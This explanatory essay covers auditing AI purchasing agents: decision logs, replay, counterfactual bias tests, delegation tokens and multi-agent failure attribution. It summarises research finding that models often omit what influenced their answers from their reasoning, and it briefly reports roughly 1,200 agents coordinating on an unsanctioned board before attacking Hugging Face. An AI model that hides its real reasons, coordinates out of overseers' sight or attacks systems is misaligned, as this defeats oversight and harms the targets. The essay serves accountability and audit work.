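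Precedence matters when several parties have rules for the same purchase. Suppose the manufacturer buys through an online marketplace that requires 90 days for pressure equipment, while the manufacturer's own version 8 requires 60. K's terms of sale also say that a customer must treat a certificate as continuing if K has already booked the next test. K is excluded if the strictest rule applies, but eligible if the buyer's rule takes priority over the marketplace's. If K's terms bind the buyer, the 75 days may not matter. The record has to include every rule that somebody could have applied, the result under each, and the rule that ranks them. The ranking rule has its own versions and dates, and a firm that keeps careful copies of SC-3 can easily forget to keep copies of the ranking rule.

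### The logs of policy engines

Policy engines already apply such rules. A policy engine is a separate program that other software can query for a ruling, such as whether a user may open a file. *Decision Logs*, part of the manual for the open-source engine Open Policy Agent, describes what the engine can record about each ruling. If the manufacturer ran SC-3 on this engine, a shortened entry for K might look like this.

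```
timestamp    2026-03-03T08:14:21Z   (09:14:21 in Germany)
bundles      screening, revision "2026-02-10"
path         screening/sc3/excluded
input        supplier K; delivery 2026-04-20; expiry 2026-07-04
result       true
ids          SC-3
```

A bundle is a package of policies, and the revision identifies the package that the engine had loaded when it made the decision. The log holds this identifier but not the rules, so the manufacturer has to archive every revision. Styra, which offers tools for the same engine, describes the bundle entry as covering the policy and all its dependencies. That matters for K because the program that counts the days may be a separate file, which somebody can change without touching SC-3.

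The last line, which lists the identifiers of the rules behind a ruling, appears automatically only if whoever wrote the policy labelled its rules. It includes only rules that the engine evaluated successfully. Writing an exclusion as a separate rule ("excluded if fewer than 60 days remain") is therefore safer than relying on the failure of a rule for admitting suppliers, which might leave no identifier.

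Some rules depend on data from external sources. If SC-3 checked the validity of K's certificate on the certifier's website, the same check could return a different result in September. The engine can store each such call with its response, and the documentation lists decision replay as one purpose of this. But if the entry becomes too large to upload, the engine removes the stored responses and sends the rest. Long web responses are the most likely to push an entry over the limit, so a ruling that depended on one may be the first to lose the data a reviewer needs to repeat it.

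A firm can also mask sensitive values before they leave the engine. The entry then lists which fields the engine erased or overwrote, so a reviewer can tell a hidden expiry date from one that the agent never supplied. In either case, the reviewer cannot answer K's question from the log. Settings that drop whole entries are a separate problem because they leave the record incomplete.

Even a full entry shows only which version the engine used. In the second row of the table above, the engine applied version 7 as written while version 8 was in force, and every field in its log would be accurate. To find the error, a reviewer has to compare the log with the firm's register of when each version took effect.

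### Replaying a ruling

Fatmi defines a record as complete if someone can use it to evaluate the decision again with identical inputs and to detect tampering with the decision or its place in the sequence. They must be able to do both without access to the agent's reasoning or to the systems that carried out the action.

In Faramesh, Fatmi's design, the ruling is a function of the proposed action *A*, the policy *P* and the relevant system state *S*.

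*d* = Eval(*A*, *P*, *S*), where *d* is permit, defer or deny

For the valves, *A* is "exclude K under SC-3", *P* is the version of the rule, and *S* holds the two dates and any waivers. Fatmi also puts human approvals and overrides into *S*, so a reviewer can repeat the ruling with or without an exception. Replay means evaluating the function again, possibly with a different policy or state, without acting in the outside world. The engine permits the exclusion under version 7 and denies it under version 8. The manufacturer can therefore tell K exactly what difference the version made, and can run version 8 on every other supplier that version 7 excluded.

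Fatmi's portable record contains less than this suggests. It holds a hash of the action and a hash of the state. A hash is a short code computed from some content, and it changes if the content changes. It can confirm that a copy of K's dates is genuine, but nobody can recover the dates from it. Fatmi says that replay needs no data beyond the record, but also defines replay in a way that requires looking up the action, policy and state behind their identifiers. The definition is the one to build on. If the manufacturer keeps the hashes for ten years and the registry copies for one, it can replay rulings for only one year.

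The policy has a weaker safeguard, because the sample record identifies it by a label ("policies:v12") instead of a hash. If someone corrects the text without changing the label, replay will run the corrected rule under the old name. Storing a hash of the rule's text beside the version number would reveal the change.

Fatmi tested a prototype on a single workstation, and all 10,000 determinism trials produced the same hash. The results can be this consistent because the language model takes no part in the calculation. Before evaluating a proposal, Faramesh reduces it to a standard form and discards the agent's justification and reasoning. A ruling of "permit" therefore shows that the rules allowed the exclusion, but not why the agent proposed it. Suppose twelve suppliers had certificates that were too short under version 7 and the agent proposed to drop only K. The engine would have ruled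 correctly on the one proposal it received, but K could still fairly complain of being singled out.

### A stated reason may not be the cause

Suppose instead that version 8 was in force and the software applied it, so K passed SC-3. The agent dropped K anyway under SC-9, which lets it remove suppliers that seem unlikely to deliver on time. It saved a short reason for each exclusion along with the shortlist, and K's was "limited delivery record".

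A model writes that sentence as it writes all its text, by continuing what is already there with likely words. If it wrote the sentence after the shortlist, the sentence can't have caused supplier K's exclusion and is only an explanation that fits a decision already made. If it wrote the sentence first, the sentence may well have influenced the shortlist, but so may K's country, price band or place in the list of 60, and the model need not mention any of these.

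*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates two things a reader might want to learn from a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Process is the steps the model took or the topics it considered, and influence is why it gave its answer. K wants to know about influence, but even a full trace may show only process.

Researchers can test whether a model reports what influenced its answer by introducing an influence themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

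Later results with other models are higher but vary a great deal. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a second model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest acknowledgement rate, at 84.9%, and OLMo-3-7B-Think had the tenth-highest, at 56.9%. Across the models, there was no consistent relationship between this rate and the length of the reasoning. The median length was 951 tokens for GPT-OSS-120B and 3,818 for OLMo-3-7B-Think.

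A second comparison in *Lie to Me*, which matters more for a purchasing log, searched for words connected with the hint in both the reasoning and the answer that a user sees. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in 0.0% of its answers. These rates are approximate because a keyword search is cruder than a judge, but that can't explain such a wide gap. The recorded reason "limited delivery record" is part of the answer, so a manufacturer that stores such reasons and discards the reasoning may be keeping the less informative of the two.

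The firm may not be able to get the model's original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed vendors' documentation as of May 2026. According to that documentation, OpenAI's reasoning models returned summaries of their reasoning and a count of the tokens used, but not the original text. Anthropic offered the full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, and nothing was the default for some models, including Fable. A summary adds another layer of interpretation between K and the decision. The decision record should note which of these forms the firm received, because a reviewer who finds no reasoning on file can't otherwise tell whether the model wrote none or the vendor withheld it.

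Hint tests are limited evidence about purchasing. Their questions have right answers, the researchers know which influence to look for, and they count a mention of it as success even if the rest of the reasoning is wrong. An agent that reads 60 profiles could be influenced by hundreds of things that nobody planted. The rates from these tests can't be applied to valve purchases, but they are reason enough not to assume that a logged rationale is what caused a decision.

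OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than watching its actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that long and hard reasoning has to pass through written text, because a model has nowhere else to keep its intermediate results. But leaving a supplier off a list doesn't require long or hard reasoning, so a model can do it without writing out any reasoning. The range of such tasks is also growing, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, as both UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) find.

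So the reasoning is worth keeping as a lead. Its usefulness depends on the share of real cases that a reader catches and the share of innocent cases that the reader clears. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tests how well one model can judge another from its reasoning, multiplies these two rates into a single score. A compliance officer who read the agents' reasoning and caught 80% of the exclusions in which a supplier's country played a part, while clearing 90% of the rest, would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An officer who suspected every exclusion would catch every real case but clear no innocent ones, and would score zero.

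A reviewer can check the reason recorded for excluding K by comparing K with the suppliers the agent kept, without seeing the agent's reasoning or running it again. Suppose K had made 12 deliveries in the past three years. If four of the 15 suppliers the agent kept had made fewer, "limited delivery record" can't be the whole reason. The reviewer can do this in a spreadsheet, provided the record includes delivery counts for the kept suppliers as well as the excluded ones.

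### Why a second run gives a different answer

For reasons unrelated to K, the manufacturer would learn little from running the screening once more with the same profiles to see whether K drops out.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. One different draw can change the rest of the text. If each of the 60 verdicts had a 99% chance of coming out the same on a rerun, independently of the others, the chance of getting the identical shortlist would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

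Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most likely token, which removes the random draw but not all of the variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the last digits. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider processes many customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the resulting difference in the last digits can change which one the software picks.

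Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent a model the same request, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After they rewrote the calculation so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 responses were identical, though the model ran more slowly. A firm that runs its own model can therefore make its outputs exactly repeatable, but a firm that rents one can't do so itself, because it controls neither the provider's code nor the other requests in the batch.

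Other obstacles grow with time. By September the provider may have withdrawn the model version that screened K, and some of the web pages the agent read will have changed. The manufacturer can save the pages, but only a provider, or a firm that holds the model's weights, can keep an old version running.

The manufacturer can store the model's reply and reuse it on replay, as Open Policy Agent does with an answer from a website. A reviewer can then feed the stored shortlist into the later steps and check that the software sent quote requests to the right 15 suppliers. This makes everything around the model repeatable, but the reviewer still has to take the 3 March shortlist as given.

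### Changing one fact about K

The manufacturer needs many runs to test whether a particular fact about K affects how often K drops out. It keeps the model version, the instructions and the other 59 profiles the same, changes only that fact, and compares how often K drops out with and without the change. Researchers call this a counterfactual test.

The manufacturer can start by testing the stated reason. Suppose the agent drops K in 164 of 200 runs, or 82%, when K's record shows its real 12 deliveries. The manufacturer then changes the record to 60 deliveries and runs the screening another 200 times. If the agent still drops K about 82% of the time, K's short delivery record doesn't explain the exclusion as the rationale claims.

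K suspects that it was excluded because of its country. The manufacturer restores the 12 deliveries and changes K's country from Bulgaria to Austria, and the agent now drops K in 90 of 200 runs, or 45%. The difference is 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28 to 46, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With only ten runs of each version, a result of eight exclusions against five would have been consistent with anything from a large effect of the country to none. The 400 runs use about 20 million tokens at the size of the original call. A manufacturer could afford that for a dispute, but not for every supplier in every purchase.

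This would be good evidence that the country influences how this version of the model treats K's profile, but it wouldn't establish that the country decided the outcome on 3 March. If K would drop out of 82 of 100 screenings with its Bulgarian address, and 45 of the same 100 screenings with an Austrian one, then at most 45 of the 82 would have ended the same way with the Austrian address, so the country made the difference in at least 37. It made the difference in at most 55, because K would stay in only 55 times with the Austrian address. Given that K did drop out, the chance that an Austrian address would have saved it is therefore between 37/82 and 55/82, or 45% and 67%. More runs won't narrow that range, because each run shows the outcome for only one address. K can prove that the process was biased against it, but the runs can't settle whether its country cost it its place, or even whether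 it probably did, since the range includes 50%.

If the agent had always dropped the Bulgarian K and never dropped the Austrian K, the range would shrink to almost nothing and the answer would be yes. The method can settle an individual case only when the effect is close to total.

Choosing what to change also needs care. If a Bulgarian firm is given an Austrian address but keeps its Bulgarian telephone number, the model may react to the mismatch. The country may also be a proxy for something legitimate, such as a longer delivery distance for the valves. Finding no difference wouldn't clear the agent either, because if the country and the currency on K's price list are each enough to make it reject K, changing only one won't change the outcome.

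Someone who tests twenty irrelevant facts at the usual 5% level should expect one to look important by chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a related problem with the tests of model reasoning they released in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. In some test cases noise swamped the effect of the change, so they added a filter for these, which they call cross-fit. Cross-fitting in general means picking cases with one part of the data and measuring them with another, so that a chance result that gets a case picked doesn't also distort its measurement. The manufacturer could do the same by searching for suspicious facts in the first 200 runs and testing whatever it finds on new ones.

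### People's reasons are unreliable too

A purchasing manager might reply that none of this is unique to machines. Before agents, an employee would drop a supplier and write "limited delivery record" in a memo, and nobody had the employee repeat the decision 400 times to check whether that was the real reason.

Research in psychology supports the manager. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a test in which shoppers said which of four identical pairs of stockings, laid out in a row, was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them gave its position as a reason. When asked directly, nearly all denied that position had played a part. The experiments with shopping agents found something similar half a century later.

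It would be unreasonable to demand that an agent's recorded rationale be the true cause of its decision, since no firm could meet that standard with its own staff. Firms have long dealt with unreliable reasons by fixing the criteria before offers arrive, having two people score the offers separately, and looking for patterns over many decisions. These methods also work for agents, and they depend far more on recorded facts than on anyone's account of their own motives.

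The comparison helps the manager less in other ways. An employee who dropped K in March can answer questions about it in September, however imperfectly, but the agent has no memory of the run unless the firm stored one. If someone asks the agent why it dropped K, it will write a new explanation from whatever information it has then, and it may be running on a different model. The manufacturer should not file that explanation as evidence of what happened in March. An employee's dislike of Bulgarian suppliers affects only one firm, whereas thousands of firms may be using a model with the same bias.

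On the other hand, a model can judge the same 60 profiles 200 times without remembering its earlier judgements, which an employee can't do. This makes its biases easier to measure than a person's as long as the inputs and the model version are still available, so a firm that discards them loses the one advantage the agent had over the memo.

The rationale can still be useful even if it didn't cause the decision. Someone at the manufacturer can treat "limited delivery record" as a proposed justification and check that it is true of K, that SC-9 allows it as a ground, and that the firm applied it equally to the 15 suppliers it kept. If all three hold, that person can adopt it under their own name. The record should have separate fields for the agent's sentence and the reason the firm is prepared to defend. K can then dispute the firm's reason without anyone having to establish what went on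 inside the model.

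## Which agent acted

Someone at the manufacturer has to know which agent excluded K before they can defend the exclusion under their own name. The decision record includes the entry "acting agent: screening agent 2.3", but that entry can be accurate and still lead K to blame the wrong agent.

Suppose no rule excluded K. The screening agent kept 15 of the 60 suppliers, rejected 44, and reported K to the orchestrating agent with the note "delivery risk, check before asking for a quote". The orchestrating agent read the note as a rejection and told the screening agent to save the 15, which it did. A trace with default settings leaves out the messages, so it could look the same as if the screening agent had dropped K on its own judgement.

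"Who did it" now has four different answers.

| What "who did it" can mean | Answer in K's case | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The credential used | `svc-purchasing`, an account that all four agents share | Access log of the supplier registry |
| The running instance that made the call | One run of screening agent 2.3 | Trace |
| The agent whose output caused the result | The orchestrating agent, which misread the note | Messages between the agents |
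| The person or unit answerable | Head of purchasing | The firm's own list of who answers for which agent |

An administrator who suspects a stolen password needs to identify the account, and an engineer who wants to repeat the run needs to identify the instance. Someone trying to stop the same thing happening to another supplier has to find the output that caused it. The head of purchasing may never have heard of K, but is the right person to receive K's complaint.

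The manufacturer can look up the account and the instance if it logged them. Finding the cause takes judgement, and an engineer could dispute the answer in the table by arguing that the note was ambiguous and that the screening agent should have written "keep, but check". The manufacturer has to decide who is answerable, preferably before the agents start work, so no log can establish it. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends that every agent have a unique identity, a named owner, a record of who approved it and a link to its credentials. These entries need dates, since the owner may have changed between March and K's letter in September.

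### Identifying a running agent

A label such as "Screening agent 2.3" doesn't fully identify an agent. The agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tools and settings, and any of these can change while the label stays the same. A provider may update the model behind a general product name, or a developer may raise the result limit of a search tool without telling the purchasing department. A fuller entry would also record the model version, instructions, tools and settings in use when the agent acted.

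```
instance      screening agent, run 0914-b
started       3 March 2026, 09:14:02, by orchestrating agent, run 0914-a
model         provider's full version name, with release date
instructions  version 2.3; hash of the full text
tools         get_supplier_profiles 1.8; save_shortlist 1.2
settings      temperature 0
credential    svc-purchasing
owner         head of purchasing, since 1 January 2026
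```

As with the text of a rule, the hash reveals an edit that left the version number unchanged. The run number distinguishes copies of the same agent. If the manufacturer starts three copies of screening agent 2.3 and each reads 20 profiles, they share every version number, but only one read K's profile. European securities rules already require investment firms to identify the algorithm behind a trading decision, and a purchasing agent could have a similar identifier.

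The record also needs a way to show that no agent acted. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long runs, found that the harness, the ordinary software that runs the agents, supplied the final answer in almost half the runs of one benchmark subset. If the harness cut K's profile to fit a size limit, it would be wrong to record "screening agent 2.3" as the actor.

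### Shared accounts and borrowed tokens

A service account is a login for software instead of a person. When all four purchasing agents use `svc-purchasing`, the registry's log shows the same name beside every query and change. An auditor could try to match the log's times to the trace, but this fails when two agents query the registry in the same second. Some firms let an agent use the login of the employee it works for. The log then shows the purchasing manager's name beside actions the manager never saw.

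Access tokens can hide the chain of delegations more subtly. An access token (unrelated to a language model's tokens) is a digital pass that a program presents to another system. An "on-behalf-of" token names both a person and the program acting for that person. Suppose the orchestrating agent holds a token that names the head of purchasing and itself. When it delegates the screening, the firm's login server issues a new token that names the head of purchasing and the screening agent. If the server includes only the latest program, the new token omits the orchestrating agent, even though that agent started the task. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes the same loss in policy engines, which typically reduce a chain of delegations to its most recent caller.

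OAuth, an open standard for giving programs access to a service on a user's behalf, can keep the whole chain. Its token exchange extension, RFC 8693, defines an entry called `act`, short for actor, which can contain another `act` entry. The central part of the screening agent's token would read as follows.

```
{
  "sub": "head-of-purchasing",
  "act": {
    "sub": "screening-agent",
    "act": {
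      "sub": "orchestrating-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `sub`, for subject, identifies the person on whose behalf the agents act. The outermost `act` names the current actor, and each `act` nested inside it names the previous actor. To obtain this token, a program sends the login server its existing token and one that identifies the new actor. The server issues a combined token, which it can sign so that the registry can detect later changes to the names.

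Nesting is optional, however. The standard also allows impersonation, where the new token names only the head of purchasing and the registry cannot detect that an agent was involved. Even with a nested token, RFC 8693 requires the receiving system to base its access decision on the current actor and the token's top-level entries. Earlier actors are for information only. A registry can therefore follow the standard and log only "screening-agent", so the manufacturer has to make sure that the registry stores the full `act` entry.

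A stored chain preserves the names and order of the agents that handed the task on. It may omit their versions, run numbers or instructions, and how much authority each one passed on is a separate question. The chain also can't show what went wrong for K. It runs from the head of purchasing through the orchestrating agent to the screening agent, but the note about K was passed in the opposite direction. The search agent does not appear in the chain, although the screening agent worked from its list.

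### From a chain to a graph of influences

A delegation chain records who gave a task to whom, but K's exclusion also depended on how the agents' outputs affected one another. The search agent's list went to the screening agent, the screening agent's note went to the orchestrating agent, and the orchestrating agent's instruction went back to the screening agent. The screening agent comes both before and after the misreading, so a single line of agents cannot represent what happened. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues say that when an outcome arises from joint behaviour, an auditor has to recover part of the graph of interactions instead of a chain.

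Several agents can easily cause a failure together. *Aegis* (2025), a dataset unrelated to the checkpoint of that name, contains 9,533 runs in which researchers planted errors to make groups of agents fail. They targeted an average of 1.9 agents in a system where models debate each other and 3.6 in a more complex one. In a much larger case in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. A record that covered only delegated tasks would omit those exchanges.

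*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) proposes fields for such a graph. Each node covers a stretch of work by one agent and records a summary, the input, the output and the agent's role in producing that output. An edge connects two nodes only if the later one reused something from the earlier one in a way connected with the failure. The edge records what the later node inherited and what effect that had. Two agents that merely acted one after the other get no edge, because an unsupported link can mislead readers.

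An edge alone would not show whether the note about K was bad or the orchestrating agent misread it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) therefore adds a judgement on whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully, misinterpreted it, adopted an unverified claim, repeated an existing error or repaired one. In one example, which has the same structure as K's case, a program correctly works out that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. An agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer.

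```
from         screening agent, run 0914-b, message 31
to           orchestrating agent, run 0914-a, message 32
passed on    K: "delivery risk, check before asking for a quote"
used as      rejection (reviewer's inference from message 32)
effect       K missing from the 15 suppliers to be saved
```

Software can record everything here except how the orchestrating agent used the note, which a reviewer has to infer. The manufacturer could avoid most of that guesswork by having the agents exchange a fixed status, such as "keep", "reject" or "refer to a person", alongside any free text. A program could then compare the status the screening agent sent with what happened to the supplier, and would catch K's case the day it happened.

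### Finding the responsible agent from a log

If nobody recorded these influences, an auditor has to work them out from the messages. Researchers have tested how well language models can do this, mostly on Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 runs in which a team of agents failed at a question or a web task. People designed the teams in 58 of the runs, and software assembled them in the other 126. Experts reviewed each log over several rounds and agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step.

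Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the definition formally. Let Δ(*i*) be 1 if correcting step *i*, and letting the run continue from there, would turn the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. The decisive step is the earliest one that passes this test,

*i*\* = min { *i* : Δ(*i*) = 1 }

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. For K, an auditor could replace "success" with "K is on the shortlist". Correcting the orchestrating agent's instruction passes the test. So might rewording the screening agent's note, which came earlier, and the formula would then name the screening agent even though its note was accurate. The formula needs someone to decide beforehand what counts as an error.

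The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method, without access to the task's correct answer, identified the right agent or the exact step.

| Method | Designed teams: agent | Designed teams: step | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log in one prompt | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Bakish and colleagues | 63.8 | 29.3 | **71.2** | **55.2** |
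| Guo and colleagues | 58.6 | 31.0 | 66.7 | 54.0 |
| Liao and colleagues | **74.1** | **32.8** | 66.7 | 50.0 |

The first two rows come from Liao and colleagues, and the figures in bold are the highest in any of the three papers' comparisons. Their own method starts at the visible failure and traces information backwards, marking where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected. It also looks for loops where agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates. As the final test, a model judges whether repairing each one would have saved the run, but nothing is rerun to check.

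The differences between the leading methods are small. Liao and colleagues beat the previous best step result for designed teams by 3.45 percentage points, or two runs out of 58. The gap between naming the agent and naming the step is much more reliable, since it appears with every method in the table. For K, this means an auditor who works from messages alone has a fair chance of picking the right agent but will often fail to identify the message that caused the failure.

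The form of the log can matter as much as the method. Bakish and colleagues gave models the same logs both raw and with consecutive steps by the same agent grouped into blocks, leaving the wording unchanged. On the assembled teams, Claude Sonnet 4 found the exact step in 20.6% of the raw logs and 48.4% of the grouped ones. The newer Claude Opus 5 rose only from 46.4% to 48.8%, presumably because it could already infer most of the grouping from the raw logs. Adding the influence graph brought Opus 5 to 52.0%. It reached 55.2% when one agent designed a graph for each log and another followed the edges back, checking each against the log.

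Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. They collected 220 new failed runs with every agent's full input, the prompts, the tool logs and the system's design. Given all of this and the correct answer to the task, their method identified the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and system information, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Letting the method also rerun the system from a suspect step raised its step accuracy only to 33.3%, so the inputs and system information helped far more than rerunning did. A manufacturer that wants to be able to find out later why the orchestrating agent dropped K should therefore store the text that agent received as well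 as the text it sent.

Researchers can also plant the errors themselves, so that they know the right answer without asking experts. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to the 2025 dataset, replays a successful run exactly up to some point and then injects a failure. It has 12,326 failed runs made this way. Guo and colleagues got 80.9% of steps right on its runs from the agent system Magentic-One, compared with 31.0% on the older dataset's 58 runs from the same system. Part of the difference may come from the length of the runs, but planted errors also seem easier to find than natural ones. In 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs with planted errors, one step differed from the system's own progress notes, and it was always the planted one. Guo and colleagues removed the notes before testing so that they couldn't reveal the error, and other users of the dataset would have to do the same.

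### Disagreement about who was responsible

These accuracy figures depend on each failure having one right answer. When Chen and colleagues had experts label runs independently, the experts' agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The experts settled the uncertain cases by discussion, so a method can lose points for an answer that one of them first gave.

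Some of the disagreement comes from how responsibility is defined. Chen and colleagues hold a checking agent responsible if it fails to catch an error it was meant to catch, because the run could still have been saved until then. If the manufacturer had an agent that compared every shortlist with the screening notes, and it missed K, they would hold that agent responsible. Under the earliest-step definition, the orchestrating agent would remain responsible because its misreading came before the check. The manufacturer should choose one of these rules before any dispute and keep it with the record. Otherwise, the owners of the two agents can use the same log to blame each other.

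Blaming the checker can also hide what went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 44 failed runs labelled "incorrect verification" and traced each error to its origin. Sixteen began with a wrong decision, sixteen with a fabrication, six with a corrupted handover, four with a misread observation and two with a defective brief. A better checker might have prevented all 44 failures, but the underlying errors would need five different repairs.

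The same study found that in 72% of failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure. In 88% of those, or about 63% of all failed runs, no agent acted on it. For K, the evidence is in the note, which reads "check" and not "reject". An auditor who reads the messages has a good chance of finding such evidence even if every agent ignored it.

All these experiments start from a run that is known to have failed. The valve purchase ended with a valid order at an agreed price, and nothing in the log marks K's exclusion as a mistake, so someone has to ask about K before any of these methods can be used. Even then, an engineer could use an answer that is wrong about a quarter of the time as a good lead, but it is too unreliable for a letter telling K which agent was at fault.

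### When only the text survives

The messages may be gone. A clerk may have pasted the agents' joint assessment of the 60 suppliers into a report without agent names, and the trace may have since expired. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains how an auditor could still identify which agents wrote the text by using implicit execution tracing, the technique of hidden statistical signals mentioned earlier.

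Each agent has a secret key that slightly raises the model's scores for some next tokens and lowers them for others, in a pattern that changes with the preceding words. Readers don't notice this marking, and it made no significant difference to accuracy in tests on arithmetic and school mathematics. Over a long enough passage, the tokens that an agent's key favours appear more often than chance would explain.

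An auditor who holds all the keys can calculate how well each token fits each agent. The auditor then averages these values over a window of *w* tokens,

*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) × [*x*ₜ(*a*) + … + *x*ₜ₊*w*₋₁(*a*)]

where *x*ⱼ(*a*) is how well token *j* fits the key of agent *a*. The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that stretch. As the window moves through the text, a lasting change in the scores marks the point where one agent stopped writing and another began.

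Nian and colleagues tested this method on conversations among four to six agents. It assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent, while language models that guessed authorship from the unmarked text stayed below 33%. This is a good result for authorship, though at best the method gets about 13% of tokens wrong.

Nian and colleagues also removed all the agents' names from failed runs in Who&When, used the hidden marks to restore them, and then asked a model which agent was to blame. The much lower figure mentioned earlier, 21.51 to 24.45%, is the share of runs in which the model named the right agent. An error in either restoring the names or assigning blame makes the answer wrong. With the original names intact, the same procedures blamed the right agent in 33 to 54% of runs. Without names or marks, they did so in 0 to 4.17%.

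The comparison with 4.17% makes the recovery look better than it is. A model given no names can hardly name anyone, but an auditor with the keys has a list of the agents. By Liao and colleagues' figures, random guessing among known agents is right in 12.0% of the designed teams and 29.1% of the assembled ones. An auditor who picked a name at random from the list might therefore do about as well as the full procedure. The marks are useful for establishing who wrote a passage, but this test gives little reason to rely on them for assigning blame.

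They also work only if the manufacturer gives every agent a key before it writes anything and can adjust the model's token scores, which a firm that rents its model may not be able to do. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the marks. Nian and colleagues assume that all the agents cooperate, and do not cover an agent that suppresses its own marks or forges another's.

If the orchestrating agent repeats the screening agent's note in its own output, the repeated words carry the orchestrating agent's mark. The method therefore identifies the last agent to write a sentence, even if another agent had the idea. It recovers the order of passages in the final text but not which agents exchanged messages. It also does not recover an agent's credential, the rule it applied or the person answerable for it. A key shows the agent's version only if the firm issues a new key with every change.

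A short note such as "delivery risk, check before asking for a quote" may have too few tokens for a reliable average. The saved shortlist helps K even less, because it lists 15 other names and has no text about K for an auditor to test.

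## Who authorised what

The manufacturer also has to show that the agent that dropped K had permission to do so. The decision record cites mandate M-112, which lets the screening agent drop suppliers under rules SC-1 to SC-9 but not order anything. The negotiating agent needed a separate authorisation to place the order for 186,000 euros, because the order committed the firm to spending money.

A mandate is easy to confuse with a credential, an instruction or an intention.

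| | What it is | For the negotiating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | What the firm's systems let the agent do | A login to the ordering system, good for orders up to 500,000 euros |
| Instruction | What somebody told the agent | "Order the valves from the best of these three suppliers, for at most 190,000 euros" |
| Mandate | What the principal authorised | Order valves for purchase V-17, up to 200,000 euros, until 31 March |
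| Intention | What the principal wanted | Valves that the firm's own staff can repair, though nobody wrote this down |

A 195,000-euro order would stay within the credential and the mandate but violate the instruction. A 186,000-euro order for valves that only the maker can repair would comply with everything in writing but still disappoint the head of purchasing. The firm can store the credential, the instruction and the mandate word for word, but it can store the intention only as far as somebody expressed it.

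In ten design tenets from October 2026, the American standards agency NIST says firms should keep what an agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). Translating a task into a set of permissions is harder. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, call the task an agent's "mission", usually a sentence or two in ordinary language, and place its translation into permissions outside their scope. In the valve purchase, that translation turns "find us a valve supplier" into permission to drop 45 firms. If the orchestrating agent did the translating, the record should show that and who approved the result.

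### The fields of a mandate

The negotiating agent's mandate might look like this.

```
mandate      M-118, version 1
principal    the manufacturer
issuer       head of purchasing, who may commit the firm alone
             up to 250,000 euros (signing policy 12, version 3)
agent        negotiating agent 1.6, identified by its public key
acts         negotiate and order industrial valves, purchase V-17
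limits       200,000 euros in total, excluding VAT
valid        11 March 2026, 08:00, to 31 March 2026, 24:00
delegation   agent may not pass the mandate on
revocation   head of purchasing or finance director; ordering
             system checks the status at every order
```

The issuer's own authority is included because nobody can delegate more authority than they have. The public key lets others check that a signature came from this agent. The words "excluding VAT" are needed because German VAT at 19% brings the invoice to 221,340 euros, and without them a reviewer could not tell whether the order broke the limit.

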